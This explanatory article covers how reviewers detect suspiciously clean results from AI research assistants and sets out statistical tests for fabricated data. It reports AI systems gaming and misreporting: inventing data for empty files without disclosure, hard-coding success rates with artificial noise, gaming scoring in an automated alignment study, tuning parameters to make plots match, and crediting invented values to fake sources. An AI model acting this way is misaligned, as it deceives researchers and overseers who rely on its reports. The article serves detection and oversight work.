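# How human reviewers detect suspiciously clean results from AI research assistants

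## What makes a research result suspiciously clean

A research result is suspiciously clean when it has less noise, fewer failures or better agreement with expectation than the stated method should give. For example, three repeat measurements that agree to within 0.1% are unremarkable from a good laboratory balance but very odd from a blood test with a known error of 10%. Such a result gives a reviewer a reason to look further, though many turn out to be honest.

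The question has become pressing for AI research assistants, which are AI systems that carry out part or all of a study, such as analysis, experiments or writing, for a person who is responsible for it. Most are agents. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an agent as a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. It can plan its own steps, run code, query databases and correct some of its errors. Some systems go from idea to manuscript. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites FARS, a fully automated system that completed 100 papers in 228 hours at an average cost of $1,040 each.

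Checking has not sped up to match. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas and candidate solutions cheap, while testing them remains slow and costly in most fields. Reviewers were short of time already: the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

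The same shortage affects the oversight of AI, because developers now use agents for AI safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of a Claude model studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. After 800 cumulative hours, they had recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. Anthropic also found and disqualified entries in which the copies had gamed the scoring. It concluded that evaluation, rather than a lack of ideas, could become the main bottleneck in such research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect checking to get harder. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice, so those that remain are concentrated among the ones reviewers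 are least likely to catch.

### Five routes to a result that is too clean

The most direct way to produce a suspiciously clean result is to invent the data. An assistant might open an empty survey file, generate 500 plausible answers and report their average. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case by giving seven models a data file with column headings but no observations. All seven generated synthetic data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. One reported loading 2,400 rows and recommended a machine maintenance schedule based on the invented data.

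An assistant can also use hard-coded or simulated values instead of running an experiment. For example, a script that should measure how often a robot completes a task might just contain the line "success = 0.92". *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, documents a subtler case in a submission to Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI as the primary author. The code fixed a base success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported the result as 85.5 ± 4.5%. The error bar was artificial too, so scatter alone doesn't show a reviewer that an experiment was run.

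Some results look too clean because the assistant did real work but dropped or smoothed over the uncertainty. An assistant might run a chemical test six times, discard the two runs that failed and draw a smooth curve through the other four. Yang and colleagues' 11 categories of failure include implausibly narrow confidence intervals (the ranges that express how uncertain an estimate is). In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes a related problem, in which a Claude model adjusted parameters to make plots match.

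An AI assistant can inflate a result by reporting only its best run, even if every number it reports is true. If it trains the same model 20 times and the scores average 80% with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 81.9% on average, with the extra 1.9 points due to luck.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two automated research systems choose projects by their test scores. They gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, then reversed the test scores so that the project with the worst scores in training and validation (the data for choosing between versions of a model) had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that project in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% with the original scores. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%.

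Data leakage occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is trained or selected, inflating its score. For example, if an assistant splits hospital scans at random, scans of the same patient can end up in both the training and the test data. Choosing a model by its test score is also leakage, so leakage overlaps with selecting the best run. Luo and colleagues found no case of either system training on the test data, but both sometimes substituted synthetic or smaller datasets without saying so in the paper.

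Several of these routes leave recognisable patterns in code, which the checker in *VeriLoop* (2026) searches for without running the code. The patterns include constants assigned to a variable that should hold a measured score, random data generated when a file is missing, and code that keeps a model because its test score beats the previous best.

### Why fabrication does not require intent

For AI-made research, it is more useful to define fabrication as reporting data, procedures or results that do not match what was done, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In research on human misconduct, the term usually implies dishonesty. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition to the first when they report that 21.2% of the claims they checked were fabricated. They compare the paper's description with what the code does, and the reported results with what the code produces. A reviewer can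 check both by inspection but has no comparable way to determine what a language model intended.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies a similar rule to text. A response counted as fabricated if it stated as fact that a computation had run when it had not, and as honest if it hedged or only announced a plan. Two domain experts reviewed the ten responses counted as fabricated and confirmed all ten.

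Evidence also suggests that much of the problem comes from models' ordinary tendency to try to finish the task. When Yang and colleagues removed the explicit pressure to complete the work from their instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but models made synthetic data just as often. The explicit pressure therefore seems to affect mainly whether models disclose that they substituted synthetic data.

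Some cases look more like concealment. Asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a full procedure, one model supplied a missing centrifuge speed of 4,000 rpm and credited it to a "literature correlation" step. Others look like clerical error, so *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates misattributed numbers from fabricated ones. The distinction helps reviewers decide how far to trust the rest of a system's work, but it matters less for detection, because in each case the reviewer has to find a mismatch between the report and the record.

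### Measuring noise, and honest reasons for its absence

To judge whether a result has too little noise, a reviewer needs a measure of noise, such as the standard deviation, which describes how far individual values typically lie from their mean. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* gives the example of the values 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which have a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

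The standard error describes how far the mean would move if someone repeated the whole study. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values, here 1.2 / √6, or about 0.5. With 600 values of the same kind, the standard deviation would stay near 1.2, but the standard error would drop to about 0.05.

Large samples are therefore an honest cause of clean results, because the averages become steady while the individuals remain as varied as before. Another is confusing the standard error with the standard deviation. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (2024) follows up earlier reports of "surprisingly small SDs" in sports research, some of which may have been mislabelled standard errors. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a review of strength training whose authors divided a gain in squat weight by the standard error (1.7 kg) instead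 of the standard deviation (7.7 kg), which gave a standardised effect of 14.1 rather than the correct 3.1.

Tight control also removes noise. A simulation that starts from the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices, usually returns the same digits every time. Rounding can hide any remaining variation. For example, standard deviations of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 all round to 2.

A shared test set is a less obvious cause of closely matching scores, and a common one in machine learning. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately made 30% of the answers in the validation and test data wrong. Four of the five runs by The AI Scientist v2 scored between 69.49% and 69.90%. An honest experiment should give this narrow spread, because all the runs used the same questions with the same wrong answers, and any model that had learned the underlying rule would score close to 70%.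 A reader who assumed that each run used a fresh random sample of 10,000 questions would calculate a standard error of about 0.46 points and wrongly expect the four scores to span nearly a full point.

A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as the data observed, if a stated assumption is true. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, the p-value is about 0.01, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads about 1% of the time. A small p-value counts against the assumption, but it is not the probability that the assumption is true.

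Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. A study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. Ten independent studies with that power would all detect a real effect only about 11% of the time, so an unbroken run of successes can be suspiciously clean.

### Measuring how well a check works

The sensitivity of a check on research is the share of flawed work it flags. A false positive is sound work that it flags as suspect. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor the papers, code and logs of automated projects, it flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of those without a flaw.

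The chance that a flag from this auditor is right depends on the base rate, the share of all checked work that is fabricated or flawed. If 100 papers in 1,000 are flawed, the auditor would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. In the balanced test set that Luo and colleagues used, where half of the projects had the flaw, about 72% of the same auditor's flags would be right.

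Many detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an item counts as suspect. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake item higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.8, the detector would score the fake higher in about 80 of 100 random pairs of one fake and one genuine item.

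### Four levels of access

The material a reviewer can see also limits what they can detect. In paper-only review, the reviewer sees only the written report. They can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other and plausible for the method, but carefully invented data can pass both checks.

Reviewers can check much more when they have the code and data. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides this work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from it, and checking the data that the analysis starts from. Reviewers may be able to spot a hard-coded score or a leaking data split in a few lines, but they often can't tell whether the reported run was the best of several, because the files may contain only that run.

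Trace logs record the steps, commands and outputs of the AI system's research, including attempts it abandoned. The reviewers in *FARS* (2026) compared the claims in each paper with its code, logs and raw outputs.

Finally, a reviewer can rerun the work. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) reruns the submitted solution on the original scoring program and compares the new score with the one in the paper. This exposes a number that the code never produced, but not a hard-coded value or a data leak. Those reproduce perfectly, so the reviewer also has to read the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) combines rerunning with code reading for this kind of audit.

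Reviewers rarely get to choose how much of the evidence they can inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Human science has a similar problem. In a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers from their authors and could reproduce the findings of only 26% (cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).

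## Tests for results that agree too well

A reviewer who has only the written report can often calculate how much its numbers should vary by chance, and results that vary much less than that need an explanation. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin should give about 50 heads, with a standard deviation of 5. If ten people each report 49, 50 or 51 heads, no single result is odd, because that range comes up about 24% of the time. But ten honest people would all land in it only about once in two million attempts.

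For counts, statisticians usually measure the fit between results and expectation with the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If the observed counts differ from the expected ones only by chance, χ² will on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that are free to vary once the totals are fixed. Researchers normally worry about large values, which mean that a theory fits badly. To look for results that agree too well, they use the lower tail, the probability of a χ² at least as small as the one observed.

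Statisticians and psychologists developed the tests below for research done by people. The studies described here did not apply them to AI output, but the arithmetic is the same whether a person or an AI produced the numbers.

### Mendel's peas

The best-known use of the lower tail is on Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, which founded genetics. His theory predicts that when hybrid plants fertilise themselves, three offspring will show the dominant form of a trait for every one that shows the recessive form. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where an exact 3:1 ratio would give 5,493 and 1,831. Both counts are off by 19, so χ² is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or 0.26, with one degree of freedom. Chance would produce a closer fit about 39% of the time, so this result is unremarkable.

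The results agree too well when the experiments are combined. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, calculated χ² for each one and added the values. The table gives his results as Pires and Branco (2010) reproduce them in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, with the probabilities converted to lower-tail probabilities.

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | χ² | Chance of a closer fit |
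|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Ratios in egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Variation between single plants | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

With 84 degrees of freedom, χ² should be near 84, give or take about 13. Mendel's total is half the expected value. Only one row of the table is striking by itself, and the evidence is mostly that χ² is lower than expected in every row. When Pires and Branco simulated the whole series a million times, they found that the chance of a closer fit was about 2 in 100,000, rather than 7 in 100,000.

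Specialists already knew about the oddity. *Mendel the fraud?* (Radick, 2022) describes how the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon checked Mendel's figures in 1901 and wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man".

Fisher also found that some of Mendel's data agreed with the wrong prediction. Of the plants that show a dominant trait, two thirds should carry a hidden recessive copy. To find these carriers, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as pure if all ten showed the dominant form. But a carrier has a (3/4)¹⁰ chance, or 5.6%, of producing ten such offspring, so Mendel should have misclassified about that share of carriers as pure. Among 600 plants, he should have counted about 377 or 378 carriers, but he expected 400 and reported 399. Fisher calculated that the count would fall that close to 400 by chance about once in 29 tries, or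 once in 444 when he included the same problem in the three-trait experiment.

Results that match a mistaken prediction are more suspicious than results that match a correct one, because genuine data are unlikely to reproduce the researcher's mistake. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments, and suggested that Mendel was "deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected".

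Later writers have looked for explanations of Mendel's results that don't involve fraud. Ordinary carelessness is ruled out because it would not make the results vary less than independent chance events would. One possibility is that when a seed was hard to classify, Mendel chose the category that fit his theory. Fisher considered this but thought it could not account for the experiments in which Mendel classified whole plants. Other proposals are that Mendel stopped counting once a ratio looked right, or threw out plants that he suspected of contamination.

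Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated the experiments that fitted worst and reported the better of the two attempts. Suppose that he did so whenever the p-value for the fit fell below some limit α. If the theory is true and the attempts are independent, the probability that a reported p-value is at most x becomes:

- x², if x is no greater than α
- (1 + α)x − α, if x is greater than α

Without any repeats, it would be x. The model fits Mendel's data best when α is about 0.2, so he would have repeated roughly one experiment in five. On that assumption, the chance of a closer overall fit rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 34%, so the fit is no longer surprising. Mendel's paper offers some support, since it mentions several further experiments without giving their counts. But he also described repeating an experiment that had given 60:40 instead of roughly 67:33, and he reported both results.

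An AI research assistant that reruns only the disappointing experiments and keeps the better result each time would leave the same pattern as one that shifts its data towards the theory's predictions.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) go further in *Mendel's pea crosses* and argue that nothing needs explaining. They suggest that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants. If so, the experiments were not independent, and Fisher should not have added their χ² values. They also doubt that exactly ten offspring survived in every family, and note that in the three-trait experiment Mendel could have checked many more seedlings by the colour of their leaf joints. Either of these last two points weakens the argument from the wrong prediction.

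Their main claim is that earlier analyses left out four extreme ratios that Mendel had published, such as a plant with 43 round seeds and only 2 wrinkled. Including these gives 88 ratios whose χ² values add up to between 86 and 91, almost exactly as expected. However, Mendel presented those four plants as the extremes among more than 500. They contribute about 41 to the total, so the χ² values for the other 84 ratios still add up to little more than half the expected value. Ellis and colleagues concede that the four are not a random selection, but reply that the ten example plants in Fisher's analysis aren't either. The argument about independence seems stronger than the one based on the new total.

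### Standard deviations that are too similar

Fisher could use χ² because Mendel's theory predicted the counts. Most studies have no such theory, but the groups in an experiment can still resemble each other too closely. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, noticed this in a psychology paper by Sanna and colleagues, in which people served hot sauce to a stranger from a stage, from an orchestra pit or at ground level. The average servings differed widely, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations within the three groups were nearly equal, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

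A standard deviation calculated from 15 people is a rough estimate, and it should change noticeably from one group of 15 to the next. Simonsohn's measure compares the spread of the reported standard deviations with the spread that sampling error should cause:

Ψ = SD(SDs) / SE(SD), where SE(SD) ≈ SD / √(2n)

n is the number of people in each group. The three standard deviations have a standard deviation of 0.54. The pooled standard deviation is 25.11, so the standard error is 25.11 / √30, or 4.58, and Ψ is about 0.12. In genuine data, Ψ should be near 1.

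To turn Ψ into a probability, Simonsohn simulated the study:

1. Draw 15 random values for each group from a normal distribution that has the group's reported mean and the pooled standard deviation.
2. Round the values, and cut off impossible ones such as negative servings, so that they resemble the real measurements.
3. Calculate the three standard deviations and how much they differ.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and count how often they are at least as similar as the reported ones.

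Only 1.3% of the simulated studies were that uniform. The figures for the paper's other two experiments were 5.3% and 2.6%. None of the three results would justify an accusation on its own. Simonsohn then averaged Ψ over the three experiments and found that 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had an average as low as the real paper's.

The simulation assumes that the groups are independent, that the measurements are roughly normal, and that every group has the same true standard deviation. The last assumption favours the authors, because real groups usually differ somewhat, which would make such similar results even less likely.

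The assumption about the shape of the data is riskier. With yes-or-no answers, for example, the mean determines the standard deviation, which is 0.50 when half the people say yes and 0.49 when 60% do, so near-identical standard deviations would be normal. To test this, Simonsohn looked at 23 sets of results from other researchers who had used similar measures, and their standard deviations varied far more. He also obtained the raw data and drew his simulated samples from the actual observations, a method called bootstrapping, which preserves any skew or outliers. The result barely changed, with a probability of 0.00011.

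Another objection is that Simonsohn ran the test because the numbers had already struck him as odd, and anyone who reads enough papers will find a strange coincidence. He accepted that a small p-value only partly protects against this, so he looked for the same pattern in work that hadn't prompted the suspicion. An earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues, with three experiments of six to nine groups each, had an average Ψ of 0.17, which random samples would almost never produce. In a wider comparison, all 17 sets of results from Sanna and colleagues had a Ψ of 0.25 or less, compared with 4 of 39 sets from a recent issue of a psychology journal.

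The same method works for means that should be alike. In a study by Smeesters and a colleague, 12 groups took a general knowledge quiz, and the theory predicted that six would do well and six badly. Within each set of six, the means differed by only about 31% of a standard error on average. Means this similar appeared in 21 of Simonsohn's 100,000 simulations.

The raw scores were also too evenly spread. Real scores bunch together more than people expect, but in nine of the 12 groups the most common score appeared only three times, and in the other three it appeared only twice. These counts add up to 33, and a total of 33 or less also turned up in only 21 of 100,000 resamples. The two signals were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.16), so the second was nearly independent evidence.

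Smeesters suggested that mistakes in marking the quiz might be responsible. Simonsohn pointed out that marking errors add noise, and the results had too little noise. A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to an AI assistant's explanation for a suspicious table. A bug that scrambles some labels would not normally make groups agree more closely, but a bug that copies the same cached result into every row would.

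### Groups that are too well balanced

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups should differ a little in age, weight and other characteristics before the trial starts. Most reports include a table of these baseline variables. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) used such tables to test 5,087 trials.

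Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, explains why this might expose a forger. Someone who invents a trial will choose average ages that look about the same in both groups, such as 43.31 and 42.74. They probably won't realise that these numbers also imply a p-value for the difference, and that such p-values, across many variables, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

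Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, set out the method, which works as follows:

1. For each variable, use the reported means, standard deviations and group sizes to recalculate the p-value for the difference between the groups. Carlisle did this by simulation, by analysis of variance and, for two groups, by a t-test.
2. Subtract each p-value from 1, so that a low number means similar groups, and keep whichever version is closest to 0.5.
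3. Convert each number into a z-score, its equivalent position on a normal curve measured in standard deviations.
4. Combine the k z-scores with Stouffer's formula, Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k, and convert Z back into one p-value for the trial.

A combined value near 0 means the groups are too similar, and one near 1 means they are too different. Brown gives an example with five variables whose ordinary p-values are 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. Step 2 changes these to 0.05, 0.16, 0.57, 0.25 and 0.08. Their z-scores add up to −4.54, and dividing by √5 gives −2.03, or a combined p-value of 0.021. This is weak evidence, since about one honest trial in 50 would have groups at least that similar. In a second example, nine of the ten variables have p-values above 0.5, and the combined value is 0.0018.

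The method assumes that the variables are independent and roughly normal, that the trial used simple randomisation, and that the report labels its statistics correctly. Real trials often break at least one of these assumptions. *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017) focuses on three problems.

The most damaging problem is that baseline variables are usually correlated. Taller people tend to have larger lungs, for example, so two groups that match on height will probably match on lung capacity too. Stouffer's formula counts this as two separate coincidences. If every pair of k z-scores has a correlation of ρ, the formula exaggerates the combined score by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ten variables and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so an apparent 1 in 500 chance of such similar groups is really about 1 in 15.

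In a hepatitis trial that ranked among the most suspicious in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown found that one of the three baseline variables was the sum of the other two. Leaving out the sum changed the combined p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001, even before allowing for any correlation between the remaining two.

Senn raises two other objections. First, many researchers assign patients in blocks, so that each hospital has nearly equal numbers in every group. This makes the groups more alike than simple randomisation would, so they will look suspiciously similar in an analysis that ignores the blocks. Second, publication bias can distort the sample of published trials, because a chance imbalance at the start of a trial affects whether its outcome looks positive, and journals prefer positive outcomes.

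Carlisle replied in the comments on Senn's essay that he had listed correlation and blocking in his paper as possible causes, and that he couldn't correct for them without data on individual patients. He had set out to test a model that might help detect fabrication, knowing that its assumptions were wrong for some trials. He also noted that retracted trials departed from the model more than others. Senn answered that they disagreed about little, but that not combining the variables at all would avoid the correlation problem.

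The number of trials that look too similar depends heavily on the correlation assumed between their variables. In a study published in November 2026, Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from across medicine and found that 7.9% had groups in the "too similar" 5% of the scale. When they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all variables in a trial, the figure fell to 6.0%, and at 0.4 it was 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could account for another nine of the 45 trials flagged as too similar. The excess of trials with groups that were too different was larger (18.3%) and held up better under these corrections. A modest excess of well-balanced trials is therefore weak evidence of how common fabrication is, though a very extreme value in one trial can still be a good reason to ask for the data.

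Other statisticians have tried to fix the test. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* (Bland, 2013) used simulations to show that p-values from honest trials are not evenly spread when the data are skewed or correlated, or when they consist of yes-or-no answers from small groups. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* therefore compares the p-values from suspect trials with those from many authentic trials, instead of with a theoretical even spread.

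Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, replaces the p-values altogether. His model takes the difference between groups on each row of the table and estimates one multiplier, γ, for the whole trial:

1 / (true variance of the differences) = γ × 1 / (variance calculated from the reported figures)

If γ is 1, the groups differ about as much as randomisation should make them. If γ is well above 1, they are too similar. The model starts with a 50% probability that γ is exactly 1 and flags a trial when the data raise the probability that it is not 1 above 95%. Unlike Carlisle's method, the model can use percentages as well as means. But it still treats the rows as independent, so correlated variables remain a problem.

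### Too many successful studies

A set of studies can also be suspicious because all of them worked. In 2007 Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a test that compares the number of statistically significant results with the number that the studies' power should have produced. Add up the power of the n studies to get the expected number of successes, E, and call the observed number O. The test statistic is:

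A = (O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (n − E)

If O and E differ only by chance, A roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. When every study succeeded, a reviewer can skip the formula and multiply the studies' powers. Five independent studies, each with a power of 0.5, will all succeed with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The test's weak point is the studies' power, which nobody knows exactly and reviewers generally have to estimate from the effect sizes in those same studies. Selective reporting tends to exaggerate those effects, which makes the power look higher and the run of successes less surprising, so the test will miss some cases.

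Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* describes an analysis by Francis (2024) of seven experiments by Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl. The experiments tested whether walking through a virtual doorway reduces the influence of an irrelevant number on people's estimates. All seven gave a significant result, and Francis calculated the probability of this as 0.011.

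The researchers replied that they had registered their plans in advance and reported every registered study. They also cited Simonsohn's arguments that tests for excess success raise false alarms when critics choose what to test after seeing the results, or when the studies address different questions. Simonsohn had to answer the same objection about his own test.

Replication Index answers that a critic's choice of which findings to publish affects estimates of how common the problem is, but doesn't invalidate any particular p-value. That seems too generous to the critic. Someone who tests 100 honest papers should expect about one p-value as low as 0.011, so readers need to know how many papers the critic tested. The article's estimate of statistical power is better evidence. It puts the average power of the seven tests at 13%, with a range of 5% to 57%, and even at 57% all seven would succeed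 only about 2% of the time.

It also applies the related Test of Insufficient Variance, which converts each result into a z-score. Independent z-scores should have a variance of at least 1, and more if the studies differ in size or in the true effect. Multiplying the observed variance by the number of studies minus one gives a χ² value, and a very low value means that the results are too similar. Researchers who keep trying until they just reach significance tend to produce this pattern, since their results cluster slightly beyond the threshold. For the seven doorway experiments, the probability of a variance this low was 0.002. The article doesn't claim that this proves misconduct, and recommends an independent replication.

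An AI research assistant can easily produce a long list of successes to check in this way. Suppose one reports that its new training method gave a significant improvement on all 12 datasets it tried. If the comparisons were independent, honestly reported, and each had 70% power, the probability that all 12 would succeed is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the assistant tried other datasets and didn't report them.

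### A worked example with five accuracy scores

Reviewers can often apply the same kind of test to machine-learning results. Suppose an AI assistant says it trained a model five times and tested each version on a new random sample of 1,000 items. It reports accuracies of 84.1%, 84.2%, 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.1%.

The mean is 84.14%. If each item is an independent trial with that chance of success, the standard deviation of one score is √(0.8414 × 0.1586 / 1,000), or 1.16 percentage points. Honest scores would typically range over two or three points. Three of the reported scores are 0.04 points below the mean and two are 0.06 above it, so the squared differences add up to:

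3 × 0.04² + 2 × 0.06² = 0.012

Dividing by the expected variance, 1.16² or about 1.33, gives a χ² of 0.009. There are five scores and one estimated mean, which leaves 4 degrees of freedom, so χ² should be around 4. For 4 degrees of freedom the lower tail has a simple formula:

P = 1 − e^(−χ²/2) × (1 + χ²/2)

This comes to about 1 in 100,000. The curve is an approximation, because a model can't get a fraction of an item right. Counting the possible combinations of whole items gives about 1 in 50,000, which leads to the same conclusion.

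The calculation is generous to the assistant, because retraining a model usually changes its true accuracy slightly, which should spread the scores out further than the calculation assumes. If the description of the experiment is accurate, the numbers almost certainly didn't come from it.

But the description may well be an innocent mistake. If all five runs used one test set, as the runs in Luo and colleagues' experiment did, the calculation fails because a hard test lowers all five scores together. The 1.16-point error still affects how well the average score represents the model's accuracy on new items, but it no longer makes the five scores differ.

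Runs on a shared test score differently only because some get items right that others get wrong. Suppose each run has probability p of answering a particular item correctly. That item adds p(1 − p) to the variance of a run's total, and two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the runs make their errors independently, the variance of the number of correct answers is therefore half the average number of items on which two runs disagree. The table applies this to the example, in whole items.

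| Test items | Standard deviation between runs | Chance of five scores this close |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh 1,000 for each run | 1.16 points | 1 in 50,000 |
| Shared, two runs disagree on 100 | 0.71 points | 1 in 7,000 |
| Shared, two runs disagree on 20 | 0.32 points | 1 in 300 |
| Shared, two runs disagree on 2 | 0.10 points | 1 in 5 |

Five identical scores can be nearly impossible or quite ordinary, depending on how the runs were produced. If an assistant reloads one trained model five times, the runs may not differ on any item, and a reviewer should expect identical scores.

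Cross-validation falls somewhere between the two situations. A researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every score comes from different items. However, researchers often give each part the same proportion of easy and hard categories, which removes some of the variation, just as assigning patients in blocks does in a medical trial.

A reviewer who sees scores like these should therefore find out which items each run used before calculating anything. With a list of which items each run got right and wrong, the reviewer can count the disagreements between runs and use the matching row of the table. The list is also harder to fake than five percentages, because a forger would have to make 5,000 individual answers agree and disagree believably.

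## Impossible numbers and results above the attainable limit

Fisher's and Simonsohn's tests depend on an estimate of how much honest results vary, which people can dispute. A reviewer needs no such estimate to rule out a number that no data could have produced. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their mean can't be 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number, and a total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46, while 98 gives 3.50.

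Other results are arithmetically possible but better than the attainable limit, which is the best value that noise, physics or the design of the task allows. For example, a program can't finish before the computer has had time to read its data.

### Means that whole numbers can't produce

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this arithmetic into a check called GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. It has four steps:

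1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of answers: 3.47 × 28 = 97.16.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 97.
3. Divide by the number of answers and round as the report did: 97 / 28 = 3.46.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean. If they differ, the mean is impossible.

The test works best on small groups. A mean with two decimals can end in 100 different ways, but 28 answers can produce only 28 of them, so a randomly chosen wrong mean would fail about 72% of the time. With 75 answers it would fail only 25% of the time, though in an article with six wrong means, at least one would fail about 82% of the time. With 100 answers or more, every ending is possible, so the test can't catch a wrong mean. If each person's score is the average of several questions, the reviewer has to count every answer, so 28 people who answer three questions each provide 84 answers.

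Brown and Heathers searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 with means they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had substantial problems. They requested the data for 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors, many of them innocent. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula, for example, and another had left excluded participants in its sample size. With errors this common, a single GRIM failure is poor evidence of fabrication.

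Other numbers in the report can help distinguish a typing error from an invented result. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77. The t statistic, which is the difference between the means divided by its standard error, is 2.31. If someone mistypes the first mean as 5.63, that mean fails GRIM, but the reported t will still be 2.31. A reported t of 3.36, the value that a mean of 5.63 would give, would be more worrying because it would suggest that someone had calculated it from the impossible mean.

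GRIM can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic flagged several means as impossible. The researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, and allowing for this made some of the means possible. Ages cause similar trouble, because some studies record them in fractions of a year. Missing zeros do too, because software often drops the final zero, and with 16 answers a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

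### Standard deviations that don't fit the mean

Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, extended the GRIM test to standard deviations. GRIMMER checks that the mean passes GRIM, that whole numbers could produce the standard deviation, and that the mean and standard deviation are compatible. Anaya used a computer to list the possible standard deviations for each sample size, but a reviewer can also work them out from the squares of the answers.

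If every answer is a whole number, the sum of the squared answers is also a whole number. It is odd when the total of the answers is odd and even when the total is even, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even.

Suppose the 28 answers have a mean of 3.46, so they add up to 97. For a standard deviation s, the sum of the squares is:

Q = 27s² + 97²/28

Since the report rounds s to two decimals, each reported value corresponds to a small range of Q.

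| Reported standard deviation | Range of Q | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 374.6 to 375.2 | Yes, if Q is 375 |
| 1.21 | 375.2 to 375.9 | No, the range has no whole number |
| 1.22 | 375.9 to 376.6 | No, 376 is even and the total is odd |
| 1.23 | 376.6 to 377.2 | Yes, if Q is 377 |

GRIMMER is strongest when the sample and the standard deviation are small. Its result also depends on which formula the researcher used. The table assumes the usual formula for a sample, which divides by 27. The Python library NumPy divides by 28 by default, which makes a standard deviation of 1.21 possible. A reviewer of an AI assistant's work should therefore try both formulas before calling a value impossible.

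### p-values that don't match their tests

The program statcheck applies a similar check to p-values. It converts an article to plain text and searches for test results in American Psychological Association format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, and compares it with the reported value (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*).

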